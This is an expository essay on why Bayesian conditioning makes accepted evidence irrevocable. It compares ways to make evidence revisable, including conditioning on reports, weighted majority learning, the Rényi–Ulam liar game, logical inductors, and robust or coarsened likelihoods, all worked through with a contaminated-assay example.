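# Agents that cannot retract an observation: permanent evidence in Bayesian learning, and how to make evidence revisable

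## How conditioning makes an observation permanent

Bayesian learning uses probability theory to update an agent's beliefs in the light of evidence. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program. Its degrees of belief, called credences, are numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The agent learns by changing its credences, and the standard rule for doing so is called conditioning.

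Under this rule, evidence is permanent once accepted. Whatever the agent takes itself to have observed gets credence 1, and no later observation to which the agent gave a nonzero probability can lower that credence. This is fine as long as every observation is correct, but some are mistaken, and occasionally someone plants a false one.

### One assay, step by step

Suppose a laboratory tests batches of a medicine for contamination. Let H be "the batch is contaminated" and E be "the assay was positive". About one batch in ten is contaminated, so the agent's prior, its credence in H before the observation, is 0.1. The probability of a positive result is 0.9 if the batch is contaminated and 0.1 if it is clean. Statisticians call these two probabilities likelihoods.

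The conditional probability P(H given E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E). It is defined only when P(E) is above zero. Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods gives the agent's credence in each of the four combinations of H and E being true or false.

| Possibility | Before the result | After conditioning on E |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, assay positive | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Contaminated, assay negative | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |
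| Clean, assay positive | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Clean, assay negative | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks conditioning into two steps, which can be applied to such a table. The first sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, and the second multiplies the others by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The two rows with a positive assay sum to 0.18, which is P(E). Dividing each by 0.18 gives 0.5, so P(H given E) is 0.5. The assay is right nine times in ten, but clean batches are nine times as common as contaminated ones, so false positives are as common as true ones. If the result had been negative, the same steps would have given P(H given not-E) = 0.01 / 0.82, or about 0.012.

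Both surviving rows are multiplied by the same factor because both contain a positive assay. The positive result alone cannot favour one over the other, so their ratio should stay the same. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, states the general rule that learning E fixes its probability at 1 and preserves all probabilities conditional on E.

### Why the credence in E cannot come down

Write P′ for the agent's credences after it has conditioned on E. The proof of permanence takes two lines.

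1. P′(E) = P(E and E) / P(E) = 1, so P′(not-E) = 0.
2. For any F with P′(F) above zero, P′(not-E and F) cannot exceed P′(not-E), which is 0; so P′(E and F) = P′(F), and P′(E given F) = 1.

F can be anything at all: a second assay, a signed confession, a video of the technician swapping the samples. As long as the agent gives F some positive credence, conditioning on F leaves E at 1. Nor can the agent condition on not-E directly, because the ratio formula would then divide by P′(not-E), which is zero. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, draws the moral that contrary evidence "cannot even be assimilated" under the ordinary rule. (Mathematicians do have ways to condition on events of probability zero, but the ratio formula is not one of them.)

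Credence 1 behaves quite differently from a very high credence. An agent with credence 0.999999 in E gives not-E odds of about one to a million. Evidence a billion times more likely under not-E than under E would turn those odds into roughly a thousand to one in favour of not-E. If the agent's credence in E is 1, the odds on not-E are zero, and they stay at zero when multiplied by a billion.

The credence in H can still change. If a second assay has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first one's, a negative result lowers the credence in H from 0.5 back to 0.1. But the agent cannot retract E or remove what E contributed to the credence in H.

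### The assistant's correction

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, illustrates the problem with a scientist who conditions on the outcome of an experiment and later learns that a laboratory assistant misreported the measurement. The same can happen with the assay. On Monday an assistant reports a positive result and the agent conditions on E. On Tuesday the assistant admits that the report was wrong.

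The agent can take in the admission as a fact about what the assistant said on Tuesday and condition on "the assistant admits to a misreport". By the second line of the proof, its credence in E remains exactly 1. Since the agent is certain that the assay was positive, it must conclude that the admission is false and that the assistant is either confused or lying now. This holds even if the agent had always thought such an admission much more likely after a false report than after a true one, because it has already assigned zero probability to every possibility in which the report was false. Unless the admission is evidence about contamination in some other way, the agent's credence in H also stays at 0.5.

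An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* splits conditioning into two stages. First, the probability of E jumps to 1, which is not an inference from anything. Then the agent updates everything else by inference from E. The probability calculus governs the inference, but the jump comes from outside, from a sensor or an assistant, and the theory has no matching step that could lower E's probability again.

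### Retraction, negation, forgetting and change

What the agent should believe after Tuesday depends on what went wrong, and four different problems are easy to confuse.

Suppose the assistant never read the plate, wrote "positive" to save time, and has since thrown the plate away, so nobody knows what the assay showed. The agent should then retract E, that is, withdraw it as evidence without asserting that it is false. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, define the target for this kind of operation as the belief the agent would have had if it had never incorporated the data. In the example, the credence in H goes back to 0.1 and the credence in E to 0.18. In a purer case from Rescorla, the scientist learns only that the assistant is a pathological liar. The reported value may well be right, since liars sometimes tell the truth, but she has lost her reason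 for being certain of it.

If the assistant did read the plate and it was negative, the agent should learn not-E, and its credence in H should fall to about 0.012, roughly an eighth of what retraction alone would give. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) make the same distinction in logical terms in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* Withdrawing a statement only removes its assertion, whereas adding its negation while the original stays in place produces a contradiction. An agent that treats every retraction as a negation will become too confident that the batch is clean.

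Forgetting is different again, because the evidence need not be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Bill, who is certain one evening in March 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner and a year later has no idea what he ate. His credence drops from 1, which conditioning forbids, although no one has corrected him. Titelbaum's *Unlearning What You Have Learned* (2007) expands the Bayesian framework to handle agents that lose information in this way. According to Rescorla, however, Titelbaum concedes in his later book *Quitting Certainties* (2013) that the framework does not satisfactorily handle an agent that becomes certain of something because of evidence and then finds a reason to withdraw that certainty. Forgetting can even hinder retraction, because an agent that still holds 0.5 in H but has forgotten the assay lacks the information it would need to correct that credence.

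The last of the four is a change in the world. On Wednesday the laboratory filters the batch, and it is now clean. E is the proposition that Monday's assay was positive, which is still true, so the agent has nothing to retract. It only has to distinguish "contaminated on Monday" from "contaminated now".

This distinction is central to a dispute between Rescorla and the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In Williamson's example, you put a red ball and a black ball into an empty bag and then draw 10,000 times, replacing the ball each time. Every draw is red. If both balls are in the bag, the probability of such a run is one half to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 10 to the power of 3,010. That is still above zero, so conditioning leaves you certain that you put a black ball in. Williamson thinks you should lose that certainty, and he therefore rejects the rule. Rescorla replies that if you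 really were certain, you should stay certain that you put the black ball in and doubt only that it is still there, since it may have slipped out through a hole. This is right if the bag may have a hole, but it helps less if you mistook a dark red ball for a black one in poor light. In that case the original observation was wrong, and conditioning gives you no way to retract it.

### Why many Bayesians keep the rule

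According to Rescorla, Richard Jeffrey, Isaac Levi, Timothy Williamson, Michael Titelbaum and Jonathan Weisberg have all found the permanence of evidence disturbing. Most Bayesians still accept conditioning.

As Weisberg notes, an agent that conditions on two results in turn ends up with the same beliefs whichever came first. This seems right when the total information is the same, but it is also part of why the agent cannot retract E. Conditioning on E and then on the assistant's denial of E is equivalent to conditioning on "E, and the assistant denies it" all at once, and a proposition that contains E can hardly count against E.

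Another reason is the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to David Lewis and Paul Teller. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose the agent plans to adopt a credence of 0.3 in H after a positive assay, instead of the 0.5 that conditioning prescribes. Before the result is in, a bookmaker who knows the plan sells the agent two tickets at prices that match its credences. The first costs $50 and pays $100 if the batch is contaminated, with a refund if the assay is negative. The second costs $3.60 and pays $20 if the assay is positive. If the assay is positive, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket at the agent's new price of $30. The agent loses $20 on that ticket and collects $20 on the second, so its net loss is the $3.60 it paid for the second. If the assay is negative,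 the agent gets its $50 back and again loses $3.60.

The same method works against an agent that plans to retract E. Suppose that on Monday the agent is certain of E, gives a 1% chance that the assistant will admit the error on Tuesday, and plans to lower its probability for E to 0.18 if that happens. The bookmaker sells it two tickets. The first costs $100 and pays $100 if E is true, with a refund if the assistant doesn't admit the error. The second costs 82 cents and pays $82 if the assistant does. If the assistant admits the error, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for $18. The agent loses 82 cents whether or not the assistant admits the error.

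This argument is better read as an objection to combining full certainty with a plan to give it up than as an objection to ever taking evidence back. The bookmaker's profit depends on the agent's certainty on Monday. An agent that had allowed for a misreport on Monday, and then conditioned on the admission, could not be exploited this way. The argument leaves open whether the agent should drop the certainty or the plan. The usual versions also assume that whatever the agent learns is true, which is awkward when the topic is false reports. Rescorla, in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, points out that misplaced certainty arises routinely in applications and proves a version without the assumption.

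Scientific applications of Bayesian methods almost always use ordinary conditioning, and Rescorla doubts that they would remain successful if it were replaced entirely.

Defenders also have a quicker answer, that anyone who comes to doubt E was never fully certain of it. *Unlearning and Seyab's theorem* (2018) explores this idea in a dialogue. One speaker proposes that we never knew E directly; we knew something else that made E almost certain, and a new fact has now undone that support. The other replies that the "something else" could also come into doubt, and so on forever. The answer is plausible for people, but it helps less with a program that sets the probability of E to 1 because its code does so with every input. That program was certain of E, and its designer has to decide what it should do when E comes into doubt.

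*Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026), a design for robots that keep long-lived maps of their surroundings, lists the ability to retract any single piece of evidence, at least approximately, as a requirement for safe deployment. The designer of such an agent must first decide whether, when a message arrives, the agent records that the assay was positive or only that the assistant said so. The designer must then decide whether the agent accepts what it records with certainty or with something less, and which reasons for its beliefs it keeps and for how long. The robot maps merge evidence older than a set age, after which no one can separate out an individual observation. When a correction arrives, the agent needs a way to judge whether to believe it, since a forged retraction can do as much harm as a forged result.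 If the agent does believe it, there must also be a way to work out what the agent's credences would have been without the observation.

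## What one false observation costs a learner that cannot take it back

So far the mistaken assay has given the agent one wrong belief about one batch. But an observation the agent can never retract also affects how it handles everything it learns afterwards, and this harms some learners much more than others.

### Blaming the good records

Suppose the assay was negative, but the agent has conditioned on the false report that it was positive (E). The agent then reads ten other, independently made records of the same assay, and all ten list the result as negative.

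Until now the agent considered the laboratory's records reliable. Statisticians often express such an opinion as a Beta distribution over the records' possible accuracy rates. Its two parameters work like running counts of correct and incorrect records. Beta(49,1) is roughly the opinion of someone who has seen 49 correct records and one incorrect one. Its mean, 49/50 or 0.98, is the probability that the next record is correct.

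Since the agent is certain that the assay was positive, it has to count all ten records as errors, even though they were correct. Its belief about the records' reliability moves to Beta(49,11), with a mean of 49/60, or about 0.82, so it now expects almost one record in five to be wrong. Accounting for contrary evidence by blaming the source is usually called explaining away.

An agent with a credence of 0.999999 in E would have done far better. Under Beta(49,1), the probability that all ten records are correct is 49/59, or about 0.83, while the probability that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 63 billion. The records therefore move this agent from odds of a million to one in favour of E to odds of about 52,000 to one against it. Its trust in the records rises slightly, to 0.983.

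The lost trust carries over to other batches. If a record lists a new batch as contaminated, and the prior is again 0.1, an agent that trusts records at 0.98 ends up with a credence of 0.84 in contamination. An agent that trusts them at 0.82 ends up with 0.33, and would need to see 490 correct records in a row to bring its trust back to 0.98. An agent with less experience of the records can lose even more trust. If it starts at Beta(9,1), it ends at Beta(9,11), with a mean of 0.45, and then treats each entry as weak evidence for the opposite.

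These figures assume that all the records share one accuracy rate. An agent that could suspect a local fault, such as someone copying all ten records from one bad entry, would lose less trust in the rest of the archive, but it would then have a false belief about the copying.

Statisticians call the standard warning against this kind of certainty Cromwell's rule. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states the rule this way: a reasoner should give probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. "The assay was positive" is neither, so an agent that conditions on it breaks the rule, because conditioning gives it probability 1.

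### Deleting hypotheses or discounting them

A false observation can also make a learner discard the truth. For example, a laboratory might have ten reagents, each either good or spoiled. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations is a hypothesis. In each trial, the learner predicts whether a particular reagent is good, then receives a label that is supposed to give the correct answer.

The halving algorithm predicts whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict, then deletes every hypothesis that disagrees with the label. This amounts to conditioning with equal priors and no allowance for wrong labels. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were also wrong, so deleting them shrinks the set by at least half. A set of 1,024 hypotheses can be halved ten times before only one is left, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. *Optimal Learning of Logical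 Semantics from Data* (2026) proves the general bound of log2 N mistakes for N hypotheses, provided that one of them fits every label.

One false label breaks that condition. If the third reagent is good but is labeled "spoiled", the learner deletes all 512 combinations in which that reagent is good, including the true one. Correct labels for the other nine reagents then leave one hypothesis, which is right about those nine and wrong about the third. The next correct label for the third reagent deletes that hypothesis too, so the learner has none left to predict with.

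Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) proposed a remedy in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner predicts the label with more total weight behind it. After seeing the true label, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that was wrong by a fixed factor β (0 ≤ β < 1). Setting β to 0 gives the halving algorithm. With any larger β, they write, "no single inconsistency can eliminate a function".

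If β is one half, a false label halves the weight of the true hypothesis. The learner never retracts that label, and the factor of one half stays for good. It just matters less and less as the other hypotheses get more labels wrong. (A Bayesian who assumed that one label in three was wrong would arrive at the same relative weights.)

Blum's *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning* gives a short proof of how well this works. Let M be the number of mistakes the learner makes, and m the number of labels the best hypothesis gets wrong.

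1. The total weight starts at N. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong prediction, and the learner halves that part. The total therefore falls by at least a quarter, and after M mistakes it is at most N × (3/4)^M.
2. The best hypothesis still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that.
3. So (1/2)^m is at most N × (3/4)^M. Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log2 N) / log2(4/3), which is about 2.41 × (m + log2 N).

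With 1,024 hypotheses and one false label, this bound is 2.41 × 11, or 26.5, so the learner makes at most 26 mistakes. With no false labels, the limit is 24. Any prediction that disagrees with its label counts as a mistake, including a correct prediction when the label is false.

A guarantee of 24 on clean data looks expensive beside halving's 10, but most of the difference comes from the choice of β. Littlestone and Warmuth's general bound gives these limits for 1,024 hypotheses:

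| Labels the best hypothesis gets wrong | Halving (β = 0) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 24 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 15 | 26 |
| 10 | no guarantee | 50 | 48 |

Cutting hypotheses' weights to a tenth instead of deleting them adds only one mistake to the guarantee on clean data, and the learner can still recover from a false label. Deletion saves computing because the learner can stop evaluating the hypotheses it has dropped, but it offers very little extra protection against mistakes.

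### Twenty questions with a lie

The weighted majority algorithm is only one way of tolerating errors. To find how few extra questions a learner needs when some answers may be false, mathematicians have studied a version of twenty questions that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam devised independently. One player thinks of a number between one and a million, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If all the answers are true, twenty questions are enough, because 2 to the power of 20 is just over a million. *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) quotes Ulam asking how many questions would be needed if the other player could lie once or twice.

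In Ulam's liar game, finding one number among a million takes 25 yes-or-no questions if one answer may be a lie. Andrzej Pelc proved this, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a shorter proof. For 1,024 numbers, Pelc's formula gives 14 questions, four more than the 10 needed when every answer is true.

If the questioner asks q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers: one with no lie, and one for each place where the lie could occur. No two numbers can share a sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. There are only 2^q sequences, so n × (q + 1) must be at most 2^q for n numbers. For 1,024 numbers, the smallest q that satisfies this is 14, since 1,024 × 15 is 15,360 and 2^14 is 16,384. That is four more questions than would be needed if every answer were true, because the answers must also determine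 which of them, if any, was the lie.

Osthus and Watkinson also describe a strategy. The questioner first asks for the ten binary digits of the number. One candidate fits all ten answers, and ten others fit all but one. The questioner keeps all eleven and asks whether the number is in a group made up of the candidate that fits every answer and four of the others. If the answer is no, those four now conflict with two answers, and only one lie is allowed, so the questioner drops them. The seven remaining candidates each conflict with exactly one answer, so the lie must already have happened, and three truthful answers can separate them. If the answer is yes, the questioner drops the six candidates outside the group, and three more questions are again enough. The strategy takes 14 questions in total, while asking every question twice, and a third time to settle a disagreement, could take 21.

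More lies require more questions. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) cites an upper bound of log2 N + ℓ × log2 log2 N questions for ℓ lies, plus a term that depends only on ℓ. With 1,024 numbers, the middle term adds about 3.3 questions per lie.

All this assumes that the questioner can ask about any group of numbers. *On the Rényi-Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (2021) proves that when each question can cover at most k of n numbers, each additional lie allowed requires at least n/k more questions, rounded down. For the 1,024 numbers, that is at least 32 more questions if the questioner can check only 32 numbers at a time, and at least 1,024 more if it can check only one. In the one-at-a-time case, the other player can answer no for every number on the list, which leaves each number with just one answer against it. An agent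 that cannot choose informative checks may therefore need far more than the few extra checks that would otherwise be enough to tolerate errors.

### A list of theorems that only grows

The logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues has a different weakness. It is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works alongside a "deductive process", which publishes a list of theorems each day. By definition, each list contains everything on the previous day's list, so the process can add a sentence but never remove one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same idea, likens the process to a theorem prover for a "trusted" theory.

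The probabilities work like prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited amount. On any given day, a strategy's holdings are valued in every "world" consistent with the list so far, where a world is an assignment of true and false to sentences.

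The inductor can recover from serious errors in its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day. It can also learn to distrust inconsistent theories, often long before anyone has found the contradiction. But the theorems about its good behaviour assume that the theory behind its own list is consistent, and they imply that the probability it gives each item on the list tends to 1.

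If the process lists a falsehood that is consistent with everything else it ever lists, the guarantees still hold, but for the wrong theory. In the limit, the inductor becomes certain of the falsehood and everything that follows from it. One such falsehood is "arithmetic is inconsistent", which arithmetic cannot refute if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If the falsehood contradicts another sentence on the list, the guarantees disappear. No world is then consistent with the list, so there are no worlds in which to value anyone's holdings. By definition, no strategy can count as exploiting the market, whatever the prices are. A program that forever gave "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of zero would qualify as a logical inductor. The paper's algorithm also fails, because one of its steps takes a minimum over the consistent worlds and there are none. A conditioning agent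 fails in a similar way when it has to divide by a probability of zero.

The assumption is reasonable for mathematics, since a sound theorem prover working from true axioms doesn't list falsehoods. It is less safe for observations, which are wrong much more often. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning an inductor on a sentence produces an inductor for the theory with that sentence added, and they suggest using this to learn from empirical data. An observation added this way has the same standing as a theorem.

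### Random errors and chosen errors

The harm also depends on whether the error happened by chance or was chosen by someone. Blum distinguishes random noise, where each label has the same independent chance of being wrong, from adversarial noise, where nothing limits which labels are wrong. *On an enhancement of RNA probing data using Information Theory* (2019) makes a similar distinction in the Rényi–Ulam game. Most research on the game fixes the number of lies in advance, but if the lies are random, no strategy is sure to win, so the paper measures average accuracy instead.

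When errors are random, tolerating one false answer prevents most failures. If each answer has a 1% chance of being false, ten questions with no allowance for error identify one of 1,024 numbers about 90% of the time. The 14-question strategy succeeds about 99% of the time, because it can fail only when two or more answers are false. But an opponent who is allowed two lies can defeat it every time by lying in answer to the first two questions.

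The choice of falsehood matters just as much for the agent that blames good records, because it loses more trust in them when more of them contradict the falsehood. Suppose it starts at Beta(49,1) and becomes certain of a falsehood that only one correct record contradicts. Its trust in the records falls to 49/51, or about 0.96. An adversary would instead pick a fact with fifty correct records behind it, and the agent's trust would fall to 0.49.

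The weighted majority bound also covers errors chosen by an adversary, since Littlestone and Warmuth assume nothing about where the labels come from. Blum shows that the learner can do better by choosing each prediction at random, with probability proportional to the weight behind it. An adversary who cannot foresee those choices can no longer guarantee a mistake whenever slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong side. With 1,024 hypotheses, one false label and β at one half, the limit on the expected number of mistakes is about 15, compared with 26 when the learner always follows the majority. Both limits rise with the number of false labels, so an adversary who can keep planting poisoned observations, for instance in a model's training data, can keep raising them.

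## Choosing whether to be certain of the report or of the fact

The standard Bayesian reply to these complaints is that the agent conditioned on the wrong thing. When the assistant hands over a record marked "positive", the agent knows for certain only that it received that record. If it conditions on receiving the record, and infers from this how likely it is that the assay was positive, it can keep using ordinary conditioning and still change its mind about the assay.

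### The assay with a fallible record

Suppose the laboratory's records are wrong 2% of the time, whichever way the assay came out. Before any record arrives, the agent's credence in a positive assay (E) is 0.18, or odds of 18 to 82. A "positive" record has a probability of 0.98 if the assay was positive and 0.02 if it was negative, so it multiplies the odds by 49. The odds become 882 to 82, or a credence of about 0.915. The credence in contamination (H) is then a weighted average of 0.5, its value if the assay was positive, and 0.012, its value if the assay was negative.

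| Records received | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| One "positive" | 0.915 | 0.46 |
| One "positive", one "negative" | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Two "positive" | 0.998 | 0.499 |

A second record of equal reliability, marked "negative", divides the odds by 49 and returns both credences to their starting values. The agent has retracted nothing and is still certain, correctly, that it received a record marked "positive". If ten correct records follow one false one, this agent ends up almost certain that the assay was negative, whereas the agent that had conditioned on E concluded that the ten records were wrong. This protection only slightly weakens the effect of a single positive record, after which the credence in contamination is 0.46 instead of 0.5.

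### When a report is as good as the fact

An agent that hears "the assay was positive" and conditions on E itself is making two assumptions about the speaker.

An agent gains nothing by conditioning on the report of X instead of on X itself if it assumes that the speaker is honest and never mistaken. That assumption sets P(X | X is claimed) = 1, which leaves no probability for a false claim. If the same speaker later claims the opposite, the agent has given that message probability zero and cannot condition on it. Conditioning on reports therefore keeps evidence revisable only if the agent gives false reports some probability.

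The other assumption concerns which truths the speaker chooses to tell. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives the example of someone who rolls a die and tells you either that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4, or that it is 3, 4, 5 or 6. If both statements are true, the speaker picks one at random. If you hear the first statement, conditioning on the fact gives a probability of 1/4 for a 3. The right answer is 1/6, because a 1 or a 2 would always have led to that statement, but a 3 would have led to it only half the time.

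In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain that conditioning on a fact gives the same answer as conditioning on having been told it if the speaker is equally likely to make the statement in every possibility where it is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". It fails in the Monty Hall puzzle, where a game-show host who knows where the car is opens a door with a goat behind it. They also show that the condition holds rather rarely.

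Even when every report is true, there is a case for conditioning on the report rather than the fact, because the chance that a fact gets reported can depend on the hypothesis. This could easily happen in a laboratory. Suppose an assistant passes on every positive result from a contaminated batch but drops half of the positives from clean batches because they look doubtful. If conditioning on the positive result itself would give a credence of 0.5 in contamination, conditioning on the report should give 2/3.

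### Errors the model leaves out

The 2% error rate does not determine how the agent should respond to a correction. Two laboratories could have this rate for different reasons. In the first, the assistant always reads the plate and misreads it 2% of the time. In the second, the assistant skips the reading 4% of the time and writes down the result of a coin toss, which is wrong in half of those cases. At either laboratory, a "positive" record gives a credence of 0.915 in E.

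Then the agent learns that something went wrong with this record. At the first laboratory, that can only mean that the assay was negative, so the credence in H falls to 0.012. At the second, it means that nobody looked, so the credence in E returns to 0.18 and the credence in H to 0.1. An agent that models only misreadings will treat every withdrawn report as false, again confusing retraction with negation. It can retract a report properly by conditioning only if its model already included the possibility that nobody looked.

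It is hard to anticipate every possible report. Grünwald and Halpern discuss the puzzle of Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier who radios headquarters for help and is told that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company's area. To condition on having received this message, she would need a prior over everything headquarters might have said and when it might have said it. Grünwald and Halpern point out that she would almost certainly not have had such a prior before calling, and could not have known what form it should take until she heard the answer. She can build the model afterwards, but then she is choosing a new prior, and conditioning doesn't tell her how to choose it.

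Errors can also share a cause. Ten records may all be copies of one bad entry, or someone may have planted them. The table compares three agents that start with a credence of 0.18 in E and then see only "positive" records.

| What the agent allows for | After one record | After ten records |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 2% each | 0.915 | less than 1 in 10 quadrillion short of 1 |
| The same, plus a 1% chance that all the records are copies of one entry | 0.915 | 0.999 |
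| Independent errors, plus a 5% chance that someone has planted every record | 0.757 | 0.784 |

If the records are copies, the first agent is overconfident, and it will need about ten independent records to the contrary before it has any real doubt. After an eleventh "positive", a program that stores the agent's credence in double-precision arithmetic would round it to exactly 1, and the agent could never lower it, just as if it had conditioned on E. For the third agent, the other nine records add very little, because it would expect to see the same records if someone had planted them all. When the records are genuine, this caution keeps it from learning much from them. The 5% is also a guess, because an audit of past records can show how often assistants misread plates, but not how likely someone is to falsify this particular record.

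The agent's own log can also be wrong. Suppose the assistant's record read "negative" and someone later changed the agent's stored copy to "positive". An agent that takes its log as given is now certain that it received a report that never came, and no evidence of tampering can lower that credence. It could instead be certain only that the log now contains the word "positive" and treat the log as another fallible source, but then it needs an error model for the log, and perhaps for whatever reads the log. Grünwald and Halpern set this problem aside by assuming that the agent remembers everything it has observed.

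Even with a perfect memory and truthful messages, an agent can have too much to keep track of. In one of their examples, a computer receives statements about which of 100 people have a disease, such as "at least seven people have it". There are 2^100 possibilities, far too many to list. The computer could store the statements instead, but checking which possibilities fit all of them may be hard, and there may be too many statements to keep. If the statements might also be false, and their errors might be connected, the computer has to consider combinations of errors as well.

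### Tolerating errors nobody has described

Statisticians can allow for errors without listing their causes. Suppose the laboratory measures the concentration of a contaminant ten times, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 unit. Nine readings average 20. The tenth was also 20, but someone typed it as 200. If the agent assumes normally distributed errors and had no prior opinion about the concentration, its estimate is the plain average, 38. This is badly wrong, yet the agent gives it a standard deviation of only 0.3.

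Now suppose the agent assumes that each reading has a 5% chance of being junk, and that junk can be anything from 0 to 1,000. A reading of 200 is far more likely to be junk than a real measurement of something near 20, so the agent gives it almost no weight and estimates 20. The agent didn't need to anticipate typing errors, and it would treat an unplugged sensor the same way. If twenty more readings came in near 200, it would reverse its judgment and conclude that the first nine were the junk.

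A heavy-tailed likelihood, such as Student's t distribution, works in a similar way to a contaminated likelihood. It gives extreme readings much more probability than the normal distribution does, so a single one cannot pull the estimate far. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) tests a newer method that remains stable on regression data with heavy-tailed outliers.

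Another option is to keep the simple model and reweight the data. Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2023), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, generated 1,000 points in two tight clusters and replaced 5% of them with random points from the gap between the clusters. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, has to fit the stray points too, which distorts its estimate of the clusters. Their method moves up to a chosen share of the total weight, here 5%, from some data points to others in whatever way best suits the model, fits the model to the reweighted data, and repeats. The stray points lose most of their influence without anyone identifying them as errors.

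All these methods detect an error by how badly it fits, so they can miss a plausible one. If an adversary plants a reading of 23 instead of 200, the agent that allows for junk will consider it about 99% likely to be genuine. A false "positive" report also looks exactly like a true one.

*Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) describes a method that works without identifying individual errors. The agent assumes that the data it observed are a slightly corrupted version of true data it has not seen. It then conditions on the true data being *close* to the observed data, instead of equal to them, which gives a "coarsened" posterior. For one natural measure of closeness, the agent can approximate this posterior by raising the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + n/α), where n is the number of observations and α is larger the less corruption the agent expects. This is like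 reducing the number of observations from n to nα/(n + α), which never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson consider an experiment with two outcomes, repeated many times. One hypothesis is that the probability of a positive outcome is exactly one half, and the other is that it could be any value. The hypotheses start out equally likely. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate corruption that shifts the rate by about 0.02. Suppose the true rate is one half, but corruption has pushed the observed rate up to 51%. After 100,000 trials, the ordinary posterior probability of the true hypothesis is about one in two million, while the coarsened one is about 0.96. If the observed rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior for "one half" drops to about 0.004, so the method can still reject a hypothesis.

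With this method, however, the agent never becomes certain, however much clean data it collects. The method also discounts all observations equally, so it cannot single out the one that the assistant has just withdrawn. Nor can it preserve a hypothesis that an observation rules out entirely, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the learner that eliminated the true hypothesis about the third reagent after one false label would still eliminate it.

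Miller and Dunson present coarsening as a second-best solution. They write that if the agent can easily model how the data were corrupted, the most sensible approach is to do so. But they add that the analyst often doesn't know enough to do this, and that scientists are uncomfortable relying on complicated models they cannot interpret. An agent that expects corrections to particular reports has a further reason to model those reports individually where it can.

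### Where the signal ends

If the agent should be certain only of what it receives, its designer has to decide what counts as receiving something. *Radical Probabilism* (2020), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, presents a debate about this between two speakers. One is a "dogmatic probabilist", who thinks that every rational change of belief comes from conditioning on an observation. The other has the name and views of Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who argued that learning does not require certainty.

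In an imagined dialogue, the dogmatist looks at a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. The dogmatist says this confidence must rest on something fully certain, and Jeffrey asks what that is. It can't be that the dogmatist saw a cloth, since the object might have been something else. It can't be the light that reached the eye or the response of individual retinal cells, because the dogmatist has no detailed knowledge of either. The retina processes its signals before sending them on, the optic nerve adds noise, and the brain processes the result again. Jeffrey calls the search for a dividing line among these stages "inner-outer hocus pocus", a phrase the real Jeffrey used.

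The dogmatist is not persuaded, because all this is about human bodies and nobody would design an artificial intelligence that way on purpose. The dialogue continues beneath the essay, where the dogmatist grants that a camera can be unreliable but argues that the main system can be certain of the bits it receives from the camera. The dogmatist adds that the system need not reason about its own internal faults, because engineers can run the same computation on separate hardware and compare the results. Jeffrey answers that the error-checking is then part of the reasoning, and that it might work better if the system attached a confidence to each computation and repeated the important ones.

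Jeffrey concedes that any system must turn inputs into evidence somewhere. He rejects the idea that the AI has to represent that place in its own beliefs, as a special class of sensory propositions. For an agent that may have to retract evidence, I think the concession matters more than the remaining disagreement. A designer can make the agent certain of the fact, the record, the message or the stored bits. The closer that choice is to the reasoning itself, the less often the agent will be certain of something false, but the more it has to model about how the input relates to the fact.

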